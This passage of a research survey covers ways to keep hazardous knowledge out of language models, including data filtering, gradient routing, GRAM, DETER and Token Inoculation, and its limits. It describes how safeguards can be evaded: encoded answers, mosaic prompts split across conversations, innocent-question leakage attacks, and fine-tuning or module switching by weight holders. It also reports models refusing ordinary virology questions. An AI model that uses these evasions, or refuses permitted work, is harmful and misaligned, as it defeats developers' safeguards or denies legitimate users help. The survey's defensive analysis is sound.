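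Identifying City 50337 as Paris was much easier than reconstructing a hazardous field from a filtered corpus. The model was trained on thousands of clean examples that all bore on the same few facts, whereas real hints are scattered among millions of irrelevant documents. Its earlier training had also covered Paris extensively, so it only had to connect a new name to the city. If a filter had removed everything about Paris, a model might have placed City 50337 in northern France, but it couldn't have named the city. The results also varied a lot between prompts and training runs, and the researchers thought it unlikely that models of the time could reconstruct dangerous knowledge this way.

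### Evidence from later models

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both. On three of these, GPT-4 had learned to predict the training data no better than GPT-3.5, so its advantage came from inferring or using the hidden facts. But OpenAI may have trained the two models differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

The evidence on newer models is less direct. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on choices that always favoured the risky option. The models could then describe themselves as risky, although no training example called them that. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training to interpret examples they see later. A developer who filters pretraining and fine-tuning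 data separately could therefore miss a fact implied only by the two together.

Models can also combine facts while producing an answer. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that answers "Camilo José Cela" without first writing down the year has presumably combined two facts inside the network. In *Think Fast* (2026), the best models reliably followed chains of five or six links without writing out any steps. That test measured sequential lookup, so it doesn't show that a model can find the right six facts among everything it learned in pretraining.

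Longer chains of inference are probably harder for models. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues trained models on statements such as a < b and b < c, then tested them on the implied statement a < c. Performance changed with task complexity.

A model may also connect unrelated facts. *Generalization or Hallucination* tested five language models and attributed both their correct and their false inferences to the same tendency to associate concepts. The association yields a true conclusion if the concepts are causally related and a hallucination if they aren't. A model may therefore fill a gap left by a filter with something false, and a user without expertise couldn't easily tell.

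### Why an absent dataset proves little

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) makes a related point mathematically. It treats the harmful dataset D_H as a random sample, independent of the safe data. If the developer removes all of D_H, the trained weights Θ contain no information about it:

I(D_H; Θ) = 0

But this applies only to that sample. The safe data may still teach the model enough to do the harmful task, just as a student who has never seen an exam paper can pass by knowing the subject.

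The paper also questions how much of the tamper resistance in *Deep Ignorance* comes from missing information. Rescaling some of the unfiltered model's weights, without changing its answers, raised the number of fine-tuning updates it needed to reach 60% accuracy on the training questions from 125 to 225. The filtered model needed 150, so the unfiltered model took longer to fine-tune even though it had lost no knowledge. An attacker's training time can therefore depend on how the weights are arranged as well as on what the model has never learned.

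### The Nth Country Experiment

People have tried to reconstruct hazardous knowledge from open sources too. In 1964, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment to find out how hard it would be for another country to design a nuclear weapon. The "Nth country" is whichever country would be the next to get one.

The laboratory hired David Dobson and David Pipkorn, physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience. Robert Selden, who also had a doctorate in physics and no nuclear expertise, replaced Pipkorn the following year. The physicists had basic computing and technical support but could use only unclassified information. The experiment ended in April 1967, after three person-years of work, and the laboratory's experts apparently judged the resulting design credible. The government released a heavily redacted summary in 2003.

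The government had kept its weapon designs out of the open literature, much as a filter keeps documents out of training data, but the physicists worked one out from published physics. They could have done so even if every secret document had been withheld.

The work was slow, though, and it took trained physicists. They also knew that such weapons existed, so they knew the problem had a solution. They produced only a design on paper, and for a country that wants a nuclear weapon, getting the fissile material is usually harder than designing one. The experiment therefore shows that withholding documents may fail to keep a design secret, but it is much weaker evidence about whether withholding them prevents anyone from building the weapon.

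Many copies of a capable model could do this kind of work in parallel, so three person-years might not be much of an obstacle. The experiment can't show whether a particular model has the skill.

### Proofs and measurements

In 2026, some AI systems solved open mathematical problems. Nobody had written the proofs down, so developers could not have withheld them by removing documents that contained them. Information theory already implied that a model could derive a theorem missing from its training data, because a theorem follows from its axioms. These systems had enough computing power and skill to find some of the proofs in practice.

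Mathematics is unusually well suited to working out missing knowledge from what remains. A proof needs only axioms and earlier results, and a system can check each step by computation alone. It can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that works.

Biology often requires measurements. For example, whether a mutation helps a virus spread depends on what happens in living hosts. If the training data D neither contain the result S nor imply it, then H(S | D) is above zero, and reasoning alone cannot remove that uncertainty. A model can make an educated guess, but someone has to test it by experiment. Weapon physics is probably closer to mathematics, since published laws and constants determine much of the answer.

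The protein experiments suggest that biology falls in between, because data on other proteins made up for only part of what the filter removed. A deployed system could also ask a user with a laboratory to make the missing measurements.

The need for practical know-how also makes misuse harder. Scientists learn many laboratory skills by watching others and correcting their own mistakes, and they may never write them down. Filtering doesn't create this obstacle, because skills that were never written down are missing from unfiltered training data too. Filtering makes the most difference for published knowledge that would be hard to work out again, such as the results of long experiments.

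### Harmless answers that add up

A user may not need the model to infer anything forbidden. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, examined whether a developer can prevent this by checking what goes into and comes out of a model. They define censorship as a function f that passes a text x if it belongs to a set P of permitted texts, and otherwise replaces it with a permitted text x′, such as a refusal:

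f(x) = x if x is in P, and x′ otherwise

A syntactic rule defines P by patterns, such as words on a list. A semantic rule defines it by meaning, for example by forbidding instructions for illegal acts.

Glukhov and colleagues argue that semantic censorship can't be completely reliable. When the text is a computer program, Rice's theorem implies that no general method can decide for every program whether its behaviour is allowed. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is finite, but checking programs is also hard in practice, as malware detection shows.

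In their other argument, a user tells the model to encode its answer in a code the user can decode. For any forbidden text, some code turns it into a harmless-looking one. If the censor can't determine which codes the user knows, any output could be an encoded forbidden text, so blocking all forbidden text requires blocking every output. The proof assumes that a model can follow any encoding instructions correctly. The researchers note that models of the time often couldn't, although a tool for running programs would help.

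Dataset restriction has an advantage over censorship when a user asks a model to encode a forbidden answer. The model cannot encode information it does not have, so leaving that information out of the training data defeats the trick whichever code the user chooses.

Restriction does less against what Glukhov and colleagues call Mosaic Prompts. They write a forbidden text w as permitted pieces e₁ to eₙ put together according to a structure S:

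w = S({e₁, e₂, …, eₙ})

One example is ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Many of its functions also have ordinary uses, so a user could request them in separate conversations and combine them. A censor that sees one conversation at a time can't recognise the whole program. Filtering the training data wouldn't help much either, because these functions belong to the retain domain.

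But the user still needs to know the structure S. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a model that supplies the letters of the alphabet has technically supplied every forbidden text, but nobody could use the letters to write a secret they didn't already know. For a scientific task, the structure may be the hardest part, because it includes which steps are necessary and in what order. An unfiltered model might explain the structure too, but filtering the training data makes that less likely, even if the model can still provide the pieces.

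### Measuring and limiting the leak

In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to measure how much harmless answers help an attacker. They distinguished a security adversary, who tries to make the model produce a forbidden output, from an inferential adversary, who only wants to learn a forbidden fact, whether or not the model states it. Security adversaries use jailbreaks, which ordinary safety tests check for.

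Let q be the attacker's real question, a* its correct answer and h everything the attacker learned from the model. The impermissible information leakage is

IIL = p(a* | h, q) · log [ p(a* | h, q) / p(a* | q) ]

where p(a* | q) is the attacker's confidence in the right answer beforehand and p(a* | h, q) is the confidence afterwards. The logarithm measures how many times more confident the attacker has become. Multiplying it by the final confidence gives more weight to attackers who end up nearly sure. For example, an attacker who goes from 10% to 90% scores about 1.98 with natural logarithms, while one who goes from 0.1% to 0.9% scores about 0.02, although both became nine times more confident.

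The researchers tested this on questions that a safety classifier had flagged as unsafe, taken from WMDP-Bio and the matching chemistry test. A small language model acted as the attacker and questioned a larger model, while the same classifier screened the questions and answers. In one version of the attack, the small model tried to jailbreak the larger one. In the other, it asked harmless-looking related questions and worked out the answer itself.

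With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as the attacker, leakage on biology averaged 0.95 for the innocent questions and 0.43 for the jailbreak. Each attack had about six exchanges, in which the classifier raised an average of 0.34 flags for the innocent questions and 1.15 for the jailbreak. An 8-billion-parameter Llama attacker also learned more from the innocent questions. The difference was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons, but not for the Mistral attacker on chemistry.

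This shows that a developer can't judge safety by checking answers one at a time. But the study wasn't designed to test a model with filtered training data. A model that had never learned the field would presumably answer many of the related questions badly, as Rathi and Radford's models did with questions about health. Multiple-choice questions also give the attacker a list of answers that includes the right one, and a real project has no such list.

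Glukhov and colleagues then define a safety requirement called information censorship, under which the expected leakage must stay below a limit ε for every set of k questions and every kind of attacker under consideration. Unlike mutual information, this measure of leakage does not count anything that makes an attacker more confident in a harmless conclusion.

They describe a simple system that meets the condition for single questions. It returns the model's real answer with probability

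t = min(ε / worst-case leakage, 1)

and otherwise returns nothing. Suppose the most revealing question would leak 0.5, and the developer wants no more than 0.1 to leak over ten questions. If the answers don't reveal more together than they do separately, the limit for each question is 0.01. The system can then answer only 2% of the time, and it has to treat honest users the same way. The researchers prove a more general trade-off too: a system that limits leakage must also limit what honest users can learn, unless what they want to know has little to do with the forbidden subject.

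Real developers are unlikely to accept a 2% answer rate and would have trouble finding the worst-case leakage across all possible questions. The mathematics mainly explains why there is no easy solution. To stop harmless pieces of information from adding up, a developer has to withhold some of them by censoring answers or removing more training data.

### Whether removal stays useful

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues developed GRAM, a method that confines hazardous knowledge to removable parts of a model. In a 2026 exchange accompanying their post on the forum LessWrong, the question was whether GRAM stays useful once models can learn continually and re-derive any missing knowledge. The reply was that it does, and that the same question and answer apply to data filtering.

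The results above give a reason to doubt that filtering training data reliably limits what a model can reveal. The Nth Country physicists designed a nuclear weapon without secret documents, and AI systems have found proofs that no document contained. Models also keep getting better at reasoning, so a filter that works on this year's models might fail on later ones trained on the same filtered text.

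In the reply's example, a user puts a huge amount of virology in an advanced model's prompt and asks it to derive dangerous instructions. If the model is closed, the developer could notice this material and step in before the model answers. Even if the model could succeed, according to the reply, this would be no worse for safety than letting it learn virology in training. The user would also need more computation, because the model would first have to process millions of tokens.

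Both arguments have limits. Nobody monitors the prompts of an open-weight model, so the only remaining obstacle is the extra cost, and computing tends to get cheaper. The reply also sets aside continual learning, in which a model's weights keep changing after deployment. Such a model could absorb the missing field gradually from many users, with no single prompt looking alarming. Inference during training is equally hard to monitor because the model never writes the steps down.

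The case for removing data is stronger in experimental fields than either side of the exchange says explicitly. A model can check the proof of a theorem it re-derives, but it would need a laboratory to find out whether a re-derived laboratory method works. If each step had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a twenty-step method would be entirely right only about 12% of the time. An expert might spot the bad steps, but someone who needed the model's help probably wouldn't.

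## Confining or suppressing knowledge during training

Filtering has two weaknesses that a better classifier can reduce but not remove. The model learns from any unwanted text that gets through, and each filtered corpus produces only one model. A developer who wants to give vetted laboratories a version with virology knowledge and everyone else a version without it has to train two models. Some newer methods control which weights each text updates, and others train the model to suppress knowledge of the unwanted subject.

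### Gradient routing on one story

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) trained a 28-million-parameter model on simple children's stories and tried to remove what it learned about forests. The forget domain was any story containing a word such as "tree", "forest" or "woodland", about 20% of the data. Before training, they added extra neurons to some of the model's layers. A neuron is a unit that passes one number to later parts of the network.

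Suppose a story says that a fox slept under a tree. The word "tree" gives the story its label. The whole network, including the extra neurons, predicts each next token as usual. Ordinary training would then adjust all the weights to reduce the error, but gradient routing applies a mask that depends on the label. If a is the output of a layer's neurons, the layer passes on

h = m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

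where m is 1 for neurons that may learn from this text and 0 for the others. The function stop(a) has the same value as a, but training treats it as a constant. The mask therefore doesn't change the prediction, only which neurons learn from the error. For the fox story, m is 1 for the extra neurons and 0 for the original ones in the same layers. Stories without a label update the whole network.

After training, the researchers deleted the extra neurons, which removed most of what the model had learned about forests. They then fine-tuned the model very briefly on other stories, because the rest of the network had come to rely on the deleted neurons.

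### Why unlabelled text can end up in the removable part

If a filter misses a forest story, the model learns from it normally. With gradient routing, much of what the model learns from an unlabelled forest story can still end up in the extra neurons. After training on labelled stories, those neurons help predict text about trees in unlabelled stories too. This leaves less error to correct, so training changes the original neurons less. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

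They saw a similar effect in a 303-million-parameter model after routing only the token "California" to a single number in the model's internal activity. After training, the tokens most closely tied to that number also included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

Absorption works only if the removable part helps predict the unlabelled text. In an older design called DEMix, each text activates only the module for its labelled domain, so an unlabelled forest story trains only the general module. Deleting the forest module from a DEMix model made it worse at forest stories only when every such story had a label.

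When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more knowledge of forests than filtering did. With complete labels, the filtered model was the hardest to retrain, and gradient routing did only about as well as the unlearning method RMU, after a correction for the general damage from routing. Gradient routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

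Cloud and colleagues also tried to confine knowledge of virology, in a model with 700 million parameters. They routed 20 tokens, such as "virus", "PCR" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons initially raised the loss by 1.69 on papers from the WMDP-Bio collection and by 1.94 on ordinary educational pages. After 32 steps of repair and a short attempt to retrain the model on two of the papers, far fewer than an attacker would have, the increases were 0.18 on the papers and 0.03 on the educational pages. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation hardly changed the figure for the papers, so the deletion affected more than those words.

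### Selective Gradient Masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version of gradient routing called Selective Gradient Masking. In every layer, the method sets aside some neurons and some attention heads, which combine information from different tokens. It treats text in three ways.

| Text | Weights used to predict it | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
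| Labelled as forget domain | All | Removable weights only |
| Labelled as retain domain | All except the removable weights | All except the removable weights |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | All | All |

During training, the model predicts some of the retained text without the removable weights, which prepares the rest of the model for their deletion. The method also lets the error signal pass back through the whole network and blocks only the final weight update. Cloud and colleagues had blocked the signal itself, which disrupted other learning.

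To measure how much unlabelled text teaches the weights that remain, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed the Spanish. In one test, they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After the deletion, the 64-million-parameter model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio leakage:

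leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

Leakage is 1 for a filter by definition. The method's leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, whereas Gu and colleagues' results suggest that larger models need better filters. If this trend continued, the method would be most useful for large models, where filtering is weakest, but even the largest model tested was tiny. The researchers also chose the unlabelled text at random, while a real classifier may miss a whole topic.

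In a more realistic test, the researchers used Selective Gradient Masking to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They labeled articles with Wikipedia's own topic classifier, and biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. They compared the method with a weak filter, which removed only these articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Selective Gradient Masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did, but its performance on the related subjects fell between that of the two filtered models. So the method seems to have removed biology found in the related articles while keeping some of their medicine and chemistry. It also slowed the learning of general knowledge by the equivalent of losing 5% or 6% of the training compute.

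Selective Gradient Masking was no harder to reverse than strict filtering. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model until its biology loss matched that of an unfiltered model. This took 13 million tokens of biology for RMU, 85 million for the weak filter, and 92 million for both the strict filter and Selective Gradient Masking. The last figure is roughly two-thirds of the approximately 137 million tokens of biology in the original corpus. The experiments measured only loss, because the models were too small to give useful results on tests such as WMDP.

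### Switching subjects on and off with GRAM

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, used gradient routing to get many versions of a model from one training run. In GRAM, the part of each layer that gradient routing usually targets has a large core and a small module for each sensitive subject. Its output is

h_out = Σ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h_in)

where E₁ is the core, the other Eᵢ are the modules, and mᵢ is 1 if a part is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on.

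When training reaches a batch of virology papers, the core and the virology module predict the text together. The module always learns from the batch, but the core learns from it only with a set probability, which was one half in the main experiment. A lower probability would separate the subjects more cleanly, but the core would then learn less that the modules could use. On general text, training sometimes switches on a random module so that the core works well with or without it.

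Roland and colleagues trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens for each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. The general text included papers in the same format as the sensitive ones, so that a difference in loss would reflect subject rather than format.

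They report results as a compute ratio, the share of its training that an unfiltered model needed to reach the tested model's loss. A ratio of 0.5 means the tested model does as well as the unfiltered one did halfway through training. The ratio is the inverse of compute slowdown when both models use the same total compute.

With complete labels, GRAM closely matched separately filtered models on general text, on the subjects it kept and on those it removed. When the researchers removed half the labels, GRAM did better than filtering, with a compute ratio on forbidden subjects of 0.60 compared with 0.85. As with the Spanish stories, the test doesn't show what happens when the missing labels are concentrated in one topic.

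Roland and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens from each forbidden domain. GRAM resisted this fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. The unlearning method MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to give nearly random predictions on a subject, lost most of its effect. In a smaller experiment with children's stories, where exact figures are available, the compute ratio on removed topics rose from 0.77 to 0.86 for GRAM, from 0.78 to 0.87 for filtering and from 0.84 to 0.98 for MaxEnt.

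Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and compared versions that kept virology but lacked the other three subjects. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering, and the compute ratio on the missing subjects fell as the models grew. In a blog post, they add that larger models are still better at those subjects in absolute terms. The larger models were also harder to retrain, partly because the test kept the amount of fine-tuning text fixed while the training data grew about 100-fold.

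The trend is least certain for the largest models. The researchers trained each model of 2 billion parameters or more only once, and the 5-billion-parameter GRAM model was unexpectedly good at virology, which it was supposed to retain. The researchers suspect that their training settings interacted badly with model size, and they marked their guess at the correct value on the graph.

One GRAM training run used about the same compute as one ordinary run, whereas filtering took five runs to produce the five versions compared. The four modules worked well together, so turning each one on or off gives 16 possible versions. Turning on a module adds about 10% to the active parameters in the layers that contain modules, so a version with all four on has about 40% more in those layers.

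A simpler method did nearly as well when every text had the right label. The researchers trained a core model on general text only, froze it, and then taught it each sensitive subject separately using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. This also matched filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters. But performance fell when they switched on several sets of added weights at once, and missing labels hurt LoRA as much as they hurt filtering, because the core model was trained on the unlabelled text.

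Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the GRAM results preliminary. The company does not use the method in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will. Nobody yet knows how to instruction-tune a GRAM model without mixing the subjects again, and some dual-use knowledge may be too closely tied to general science to separate.

### Removing single articles

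GRAM handles a few broad subjects, but a developer may need to remove a single article after a complaint. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles and could switch off any one of them. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 others. When the model trained on an article, the article's title determined which 100 neurons from the pool were active.

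The shared neurons learn from every article, with no mask on their gradients. But updates from all the other articles interfere there with learning a fact found in only one article, so that article's own neurons tend to learn it first. This leaves less error for the shared neurons to correct, as in absorption. When many articles repeat a fact, they keep reinforcing it in the shared neurons.

Ghosal and colleagues switched off an article by using the neurons of the most similar other article in its place. The model then lost most facts that only the switched-off article contained, but it kept those that appeared elsewhere. The results closely matched those of a model retrained without the article. The method is much better suited to removing a private record than knowledge of a hazardous field, because the model keeps facts stated in several articles.

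Switching off an article this way leaves its knowledge in the weights, and anyone who has them and knows how the titles map to neurons could switch it back on. The developer could instead delete the article's neurons permanently, but other articles use them too. With randomly chosen neurons, deleting 100 articles would remove this share of the pool:

1 − (1 − 100/8,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.72

The model would then lose much of what it knew from articles that nobody wanted to remove.

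### Keeping facts in an external store

A developer can avoid this problem by putting facts in a separate database that the model consults when it answers, much as SILO does with whole passages of text. When a training text gives someone's date of birth, for example, the developer could replace the date with a database lookup and mask the loss on the returned date. The model would learn to look up the date, but training would not reward the model for memorizing it. As with SILO's datastore, the developer could later delete the entry or withhold the whole database from some users.

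The weights would still contain grammar, general reasoning and the ability to make lookups, along with every fact the developer failed to move. Finding those facts is as hard as it is when filtering tokens. The model might also infer a missing entry from others it can access. A date fits easily into a database, but much of a scientific field consists of explanations and methods, which are harder to separate from the ability to reason about the subject. If the model can reason about the field, someone who obtains the database elsewhere can connect it to the model and use the missing facts immediately.

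### Training against the subject

The methods so far try to keep a subject out of some of the weights. DETER, the method from Glarou and Jaggi, filters out medical documents and also trains the model to predict them badly. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered text, it takes one step on the documents with the most medical content, in the direction that raises their loss. In its simplest form, this step is

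θ ← θ + c · η · ∇L_F(θ)

where θ stands for the weights, L_F is the loss on the medical documents, η is the current learning rate and c sets the strength of the suppression. Ordinary training subtracts the gradient instead of adding it.

This technique, gradient ascent, often damages general abilities when applied to a finished model. Here, the ordinary training steps between suppression steps probably repair much of the damage. Optimizers, the algorithms that update the weights, usually keep running averages of past gradients, and Glarou and Jaggi had to keep separate averages for the two kinds of step. In a 113-million-parameter model, loss on non-medical biology was 25.6 above that of an unfiltered model when the steps shared averages, and 0.57 above when the averages were separate.

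The table shows how many million tokens of PubMed text each model had to be trained on to match the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers. Here the researchers applied RMU to a model already trained on filtered data.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering and RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
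| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, an attack on DETER required just over 20 times as much fine-tuning as an attack on document filtering, but that was still only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. General loss was only slightly higher with DETER, although the model also became somewhat worse at biology. DETER's advantage was smaller on medical questions. By the end of a longer attack, the DETER model still did worse on them than the document-filtered model, but no worse than the token-filtered one.

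It isn't clear why the suppressed models take longer to retrain. They can't have less information about the removed documents than a filtered model, which never saw them. The suppression steps may instead arrange the weights in a way that slows learning, as rescaling did in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. If so, a different kind of fine-tuning might avoid the slowdown. Glarou and Jaggi chose the attacker's best learning rate for each model but acknowledge that they didn't test every way of modifying the weights.

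### Keeping the knowledge behind a marker

Lee, Han and Yun (2026) argue in *Mark, Don't Erase* that a model should keep hazardous knowledge, because refusing the right questions requires knowing the subject well. Their method, Token Inoculation, further trains a finished model on biology papers with a special marker before each sentence that a scoring program rates as hazardous. They then fine-tune the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker comes just before the answer, and to refuse the same questions without it. The developer never inserts the marker when serving the public.

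In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, this lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 79.2% to 17.9%. The score can fall below the 25% expected from guessing because refusals count as wrong. The average score on general biology, virology and non-science subjects fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Training the model only to refuse lowered this average to 47.9%.

When the models had to write their own answers, the one with Token Inoculation refused 87.9% of the hazardous questions but also 30.1% of ordinary virology questions. A model with refusal training alone refused 48.2% of the ordinary ones. Typing the marker into a question made the Token Inoculation model refuse slightly more often, so users couldn't unlock the answers that way.

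To support their argument, Lee and colleagues varied how many of the marked training answers were correct. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge behind the marker tended to be better at refusing hazardous questions without refusing harmless ones (a moderate correlation of 0.54 across 24 runs). This is compatible with Rathi and Radford's finding that token-filtered models were good at recognising medicine as a whole but worse at distinctions within it.

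### What someone with the weights would have

Lee and colleagues' threat model excludes attackers who have the model's weights. Such an attacker could put the marker where the model expects it, or fine-tune away the refusals. The table compares what each method would leave available to such an attacker.

| Method | What the weights contain | Resistance to further training |
|---|---|---|
| Selective Gradient Masking, after deletion | What unlabelled text taught the remaining weights | About the same as strict filtering |
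| GRAM, modules deleted | A core that learned from some of the sensitive text | About the same as filtering in a small attack |
| GRAM, modules included | All the sensitive knowledge | None, since the attacker can switch the modules on |
| Ghosal and colleagues' model, article switched off | The article's knowledge, in neurons that can be switched on again | Not relevant if the attacker can find those neurons |
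| External store, withheld | General skills and any facts the developer failed to move | Depends on whether the attacker can get the facts |
| DETER | What the filter missed, in weights trained against the subject | About 20 times that of document filtering at 1 billion parameters |
| Token Inoculation | All the hazardous knowledge, with training in how to answer | Untested, and the marker may make retraining unnecessary |

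GRAM's convenience for a closed deployment therefore creates a risk if someone steals the weights, because the thief gets every version of the model at once, including knowledge that filtering would have removed. A developer who publishes a GRAM model would have to delete the modules first. Even then, the core has learned from some of the sensitive text, so the developer can't guarantee that it won't reveal any of it. LoRA avoids this problem if the labels are right, because the core never trains on that text. The developer can then publish the core and keep the added weights private.

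Token counts from different studies can't be used to rank these methods. A filtered model with 254 million parameters needed 85 million tokens to recover in one experiment, while a filtered model four times larger needed 0.10 million in another. The main reason is probably that the studies set different targets for recovery. Shilov and colleagues used an unfiltered model that had trained on Wikipedia's biology articles and tested it on more of them. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, so a filtered model could probably match its loss on medical papers largely by learning the papers' style.

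## Choosing what to leave out

Filters and removable modules both require a developer to decide which knowledge a model should lack. The virology that could help someone start an epidemic also helps people make vaccines, so leaving it out has drawbacks as well as benefits. A developer can compare the two, but the comparison depends on numbers that nobody knows well.

### Harm prevented and value lost

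Let p be the chance per year that someone would use a model's knowledge of a subject to cause a disaster, if they had no other source, and let H be the damage. Let V be what the same knowledge is worth each year to legitimate users, if they had no other source either. In practice, both groups also have search engines, textbooks and other models. So let a be the share of the risk that disappears when the developer leaves the knowledge out, and u the share of the value that disappears. The net benefit of leaving it out is

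B = a·p·H − u·V

Any damage to the retain domain adds to the loss. In the experiments, filtering did slight damage to general knowledge and more to neighbouring subjects.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose p is 1 in 10,000 and a disaster would cost $1 trillion, so p·H is $100 million a year. Most attackers could do just as well with other sources, so leaving the knowledge out removes only 30% of the risk, which is worth $30 million a year. Legitimate users get $80 million a year from the knowledge and would lose a quarter of that, or $20 million. The developer should therefore leave it out, for a net benefit of $10 million a year.

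The table shows how the answer changes when one estimate varies and the others stay the same.

| Estimate | Value in the example | Range tried | Net benefit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster (p) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 | −$19.7 million to +$280 million |
| Damage (H) | $1 trillion | $200 billion to $5 trillion | −$14 million to +$130 million |
| Share of risk removed (a) | 30% | 5% to 60% | −$15 million to +$40 million |
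| Value to legitimate users (V) | $80 million | $40 million to $160 million | +$20 million to −$10 million |
| Share of value lost (u) | 25% | 10% to 50% | +$22 million to −$10 million |

Any of these estimates can reverse the decision, but the chance of disaster, p, matters most because it is the most uncertain. The developer breaks even when p is 1 in 15,000, and no experiment could distinguish that from 1 in 10,000. Steph Guerra of the think tank RAND says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that nobody can test the whole path to a biological weapon, because someone would have to build one. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, says in the same article that scientists don't yet agree on how much risk AI poses in biology.

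The value to legitimate users is also easy to underestimate. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a natural pandemic that costs $5 trillion, and that a model that is good at virology would speed up work on a vaccine enough to reduce the damage by a thousandth. That adds $50 million a year to V, enough to turn the net benefit in the example into a loss of $2.5 million.

### What other sources already supply

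Search engines and other models reduce both sides of the comparison. If they reduced both by the same proportion, a and u would be equal, and the decision would depend only on whether p·H exceeded V. But a and u probably differ. A virologist who loses a model's help still has colleagues and a library, and knows which papers to read. Someone without training may not know what to look up, and would lose more. However, an attacker who can fine-tune an open-weight model can put the knowledge back, which lowers a.

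OpenAI used this kind of comparison when it released its open-weight model gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how researchers trained the model to stop refusing and to do as well as possible on biology, with web browsing and data from experts. They assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing. The resulting model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on nearly every biology test. On most of the tests, at least one existing open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a little risk.

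The comparison was cautious in one respect, since the researchers did not give the competing models the same extra training and so probably underestimated them. But the reasoning has a weakness if every developer uses it. Suppose five open-weight models all know a hazardous subject. If one developer removes it, attackers can download one of the other four, so a is close to zero. If all five remove it, a could be large. Each developer can correctly conclude that filtering its own model would achieve little, and the knowledge stays available. Small increases can also add up, because each new release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

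### Where to draw the boundary

In a Financial Times article republished by The Irish Times, Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of its models, said that the information used to make a biological weapon is also used to make an antidote or vaccine. For example, vaccine designers and people who want a vaccine to fail both need to know which mutations let a virus escape the immune system.

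Even a detailed description of a project may not show what it is for. *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* (Tom's Guide) describes a scientist who wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus and study how it spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the purpose was benign. It closed the accounts involved because the work was sensitive and the users had hidden their location and aims.

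A training filter has no evidence about individual users. It has to keep or remove each document for all of them, though the document may later help thousands of people with different purposes. A developer can only estimate which kinds of text would help attackers much more than they would help everyone else. These probably include a protocol for making a pathogen more transmissible, but not an explanation of how viruses enter cells.

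Many scientists favour a narrow boundary. Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026) reports on a paper in *Science* arguing that governments should restrict only a small part of new pathogen data and leave most biological data open. Jassi Pannu, a co-author of the paper, says no expert-backed framework identifies which biological datasets are dangerous, so AI developers decide for themselves what to exclude. A narrow boundary keeps the model more useful to legitimate users, but it also leaves more of the background the model would need to infer what was removed. It makes filtering harder too, because a classifier has more trouble finding a rare subject that closely resembles the surrounding text.

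The boundary may be even harder to draw in cybersecurity, because finding a flaw in a program is part of fixing it. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic deliberately left out cybersecurity-focused training for Claude Opus 5, but the model still got better at it. In one set of tests, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, a model with much stronger cyber skills overall. It was worse at turning them into working attacks, succeeding in 4 challenges compared with 13 for Mythos 5. Leaving out the specialised training may partly explain that gap, but the two models differ in other ways too. Anthropic likewise says that any cyber skill in Claude Sonnet 5 probably comes from its general abilities. A developer can't remove those abilities without making the model worse at programming.

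### Refusals during the hantavirus outbreak

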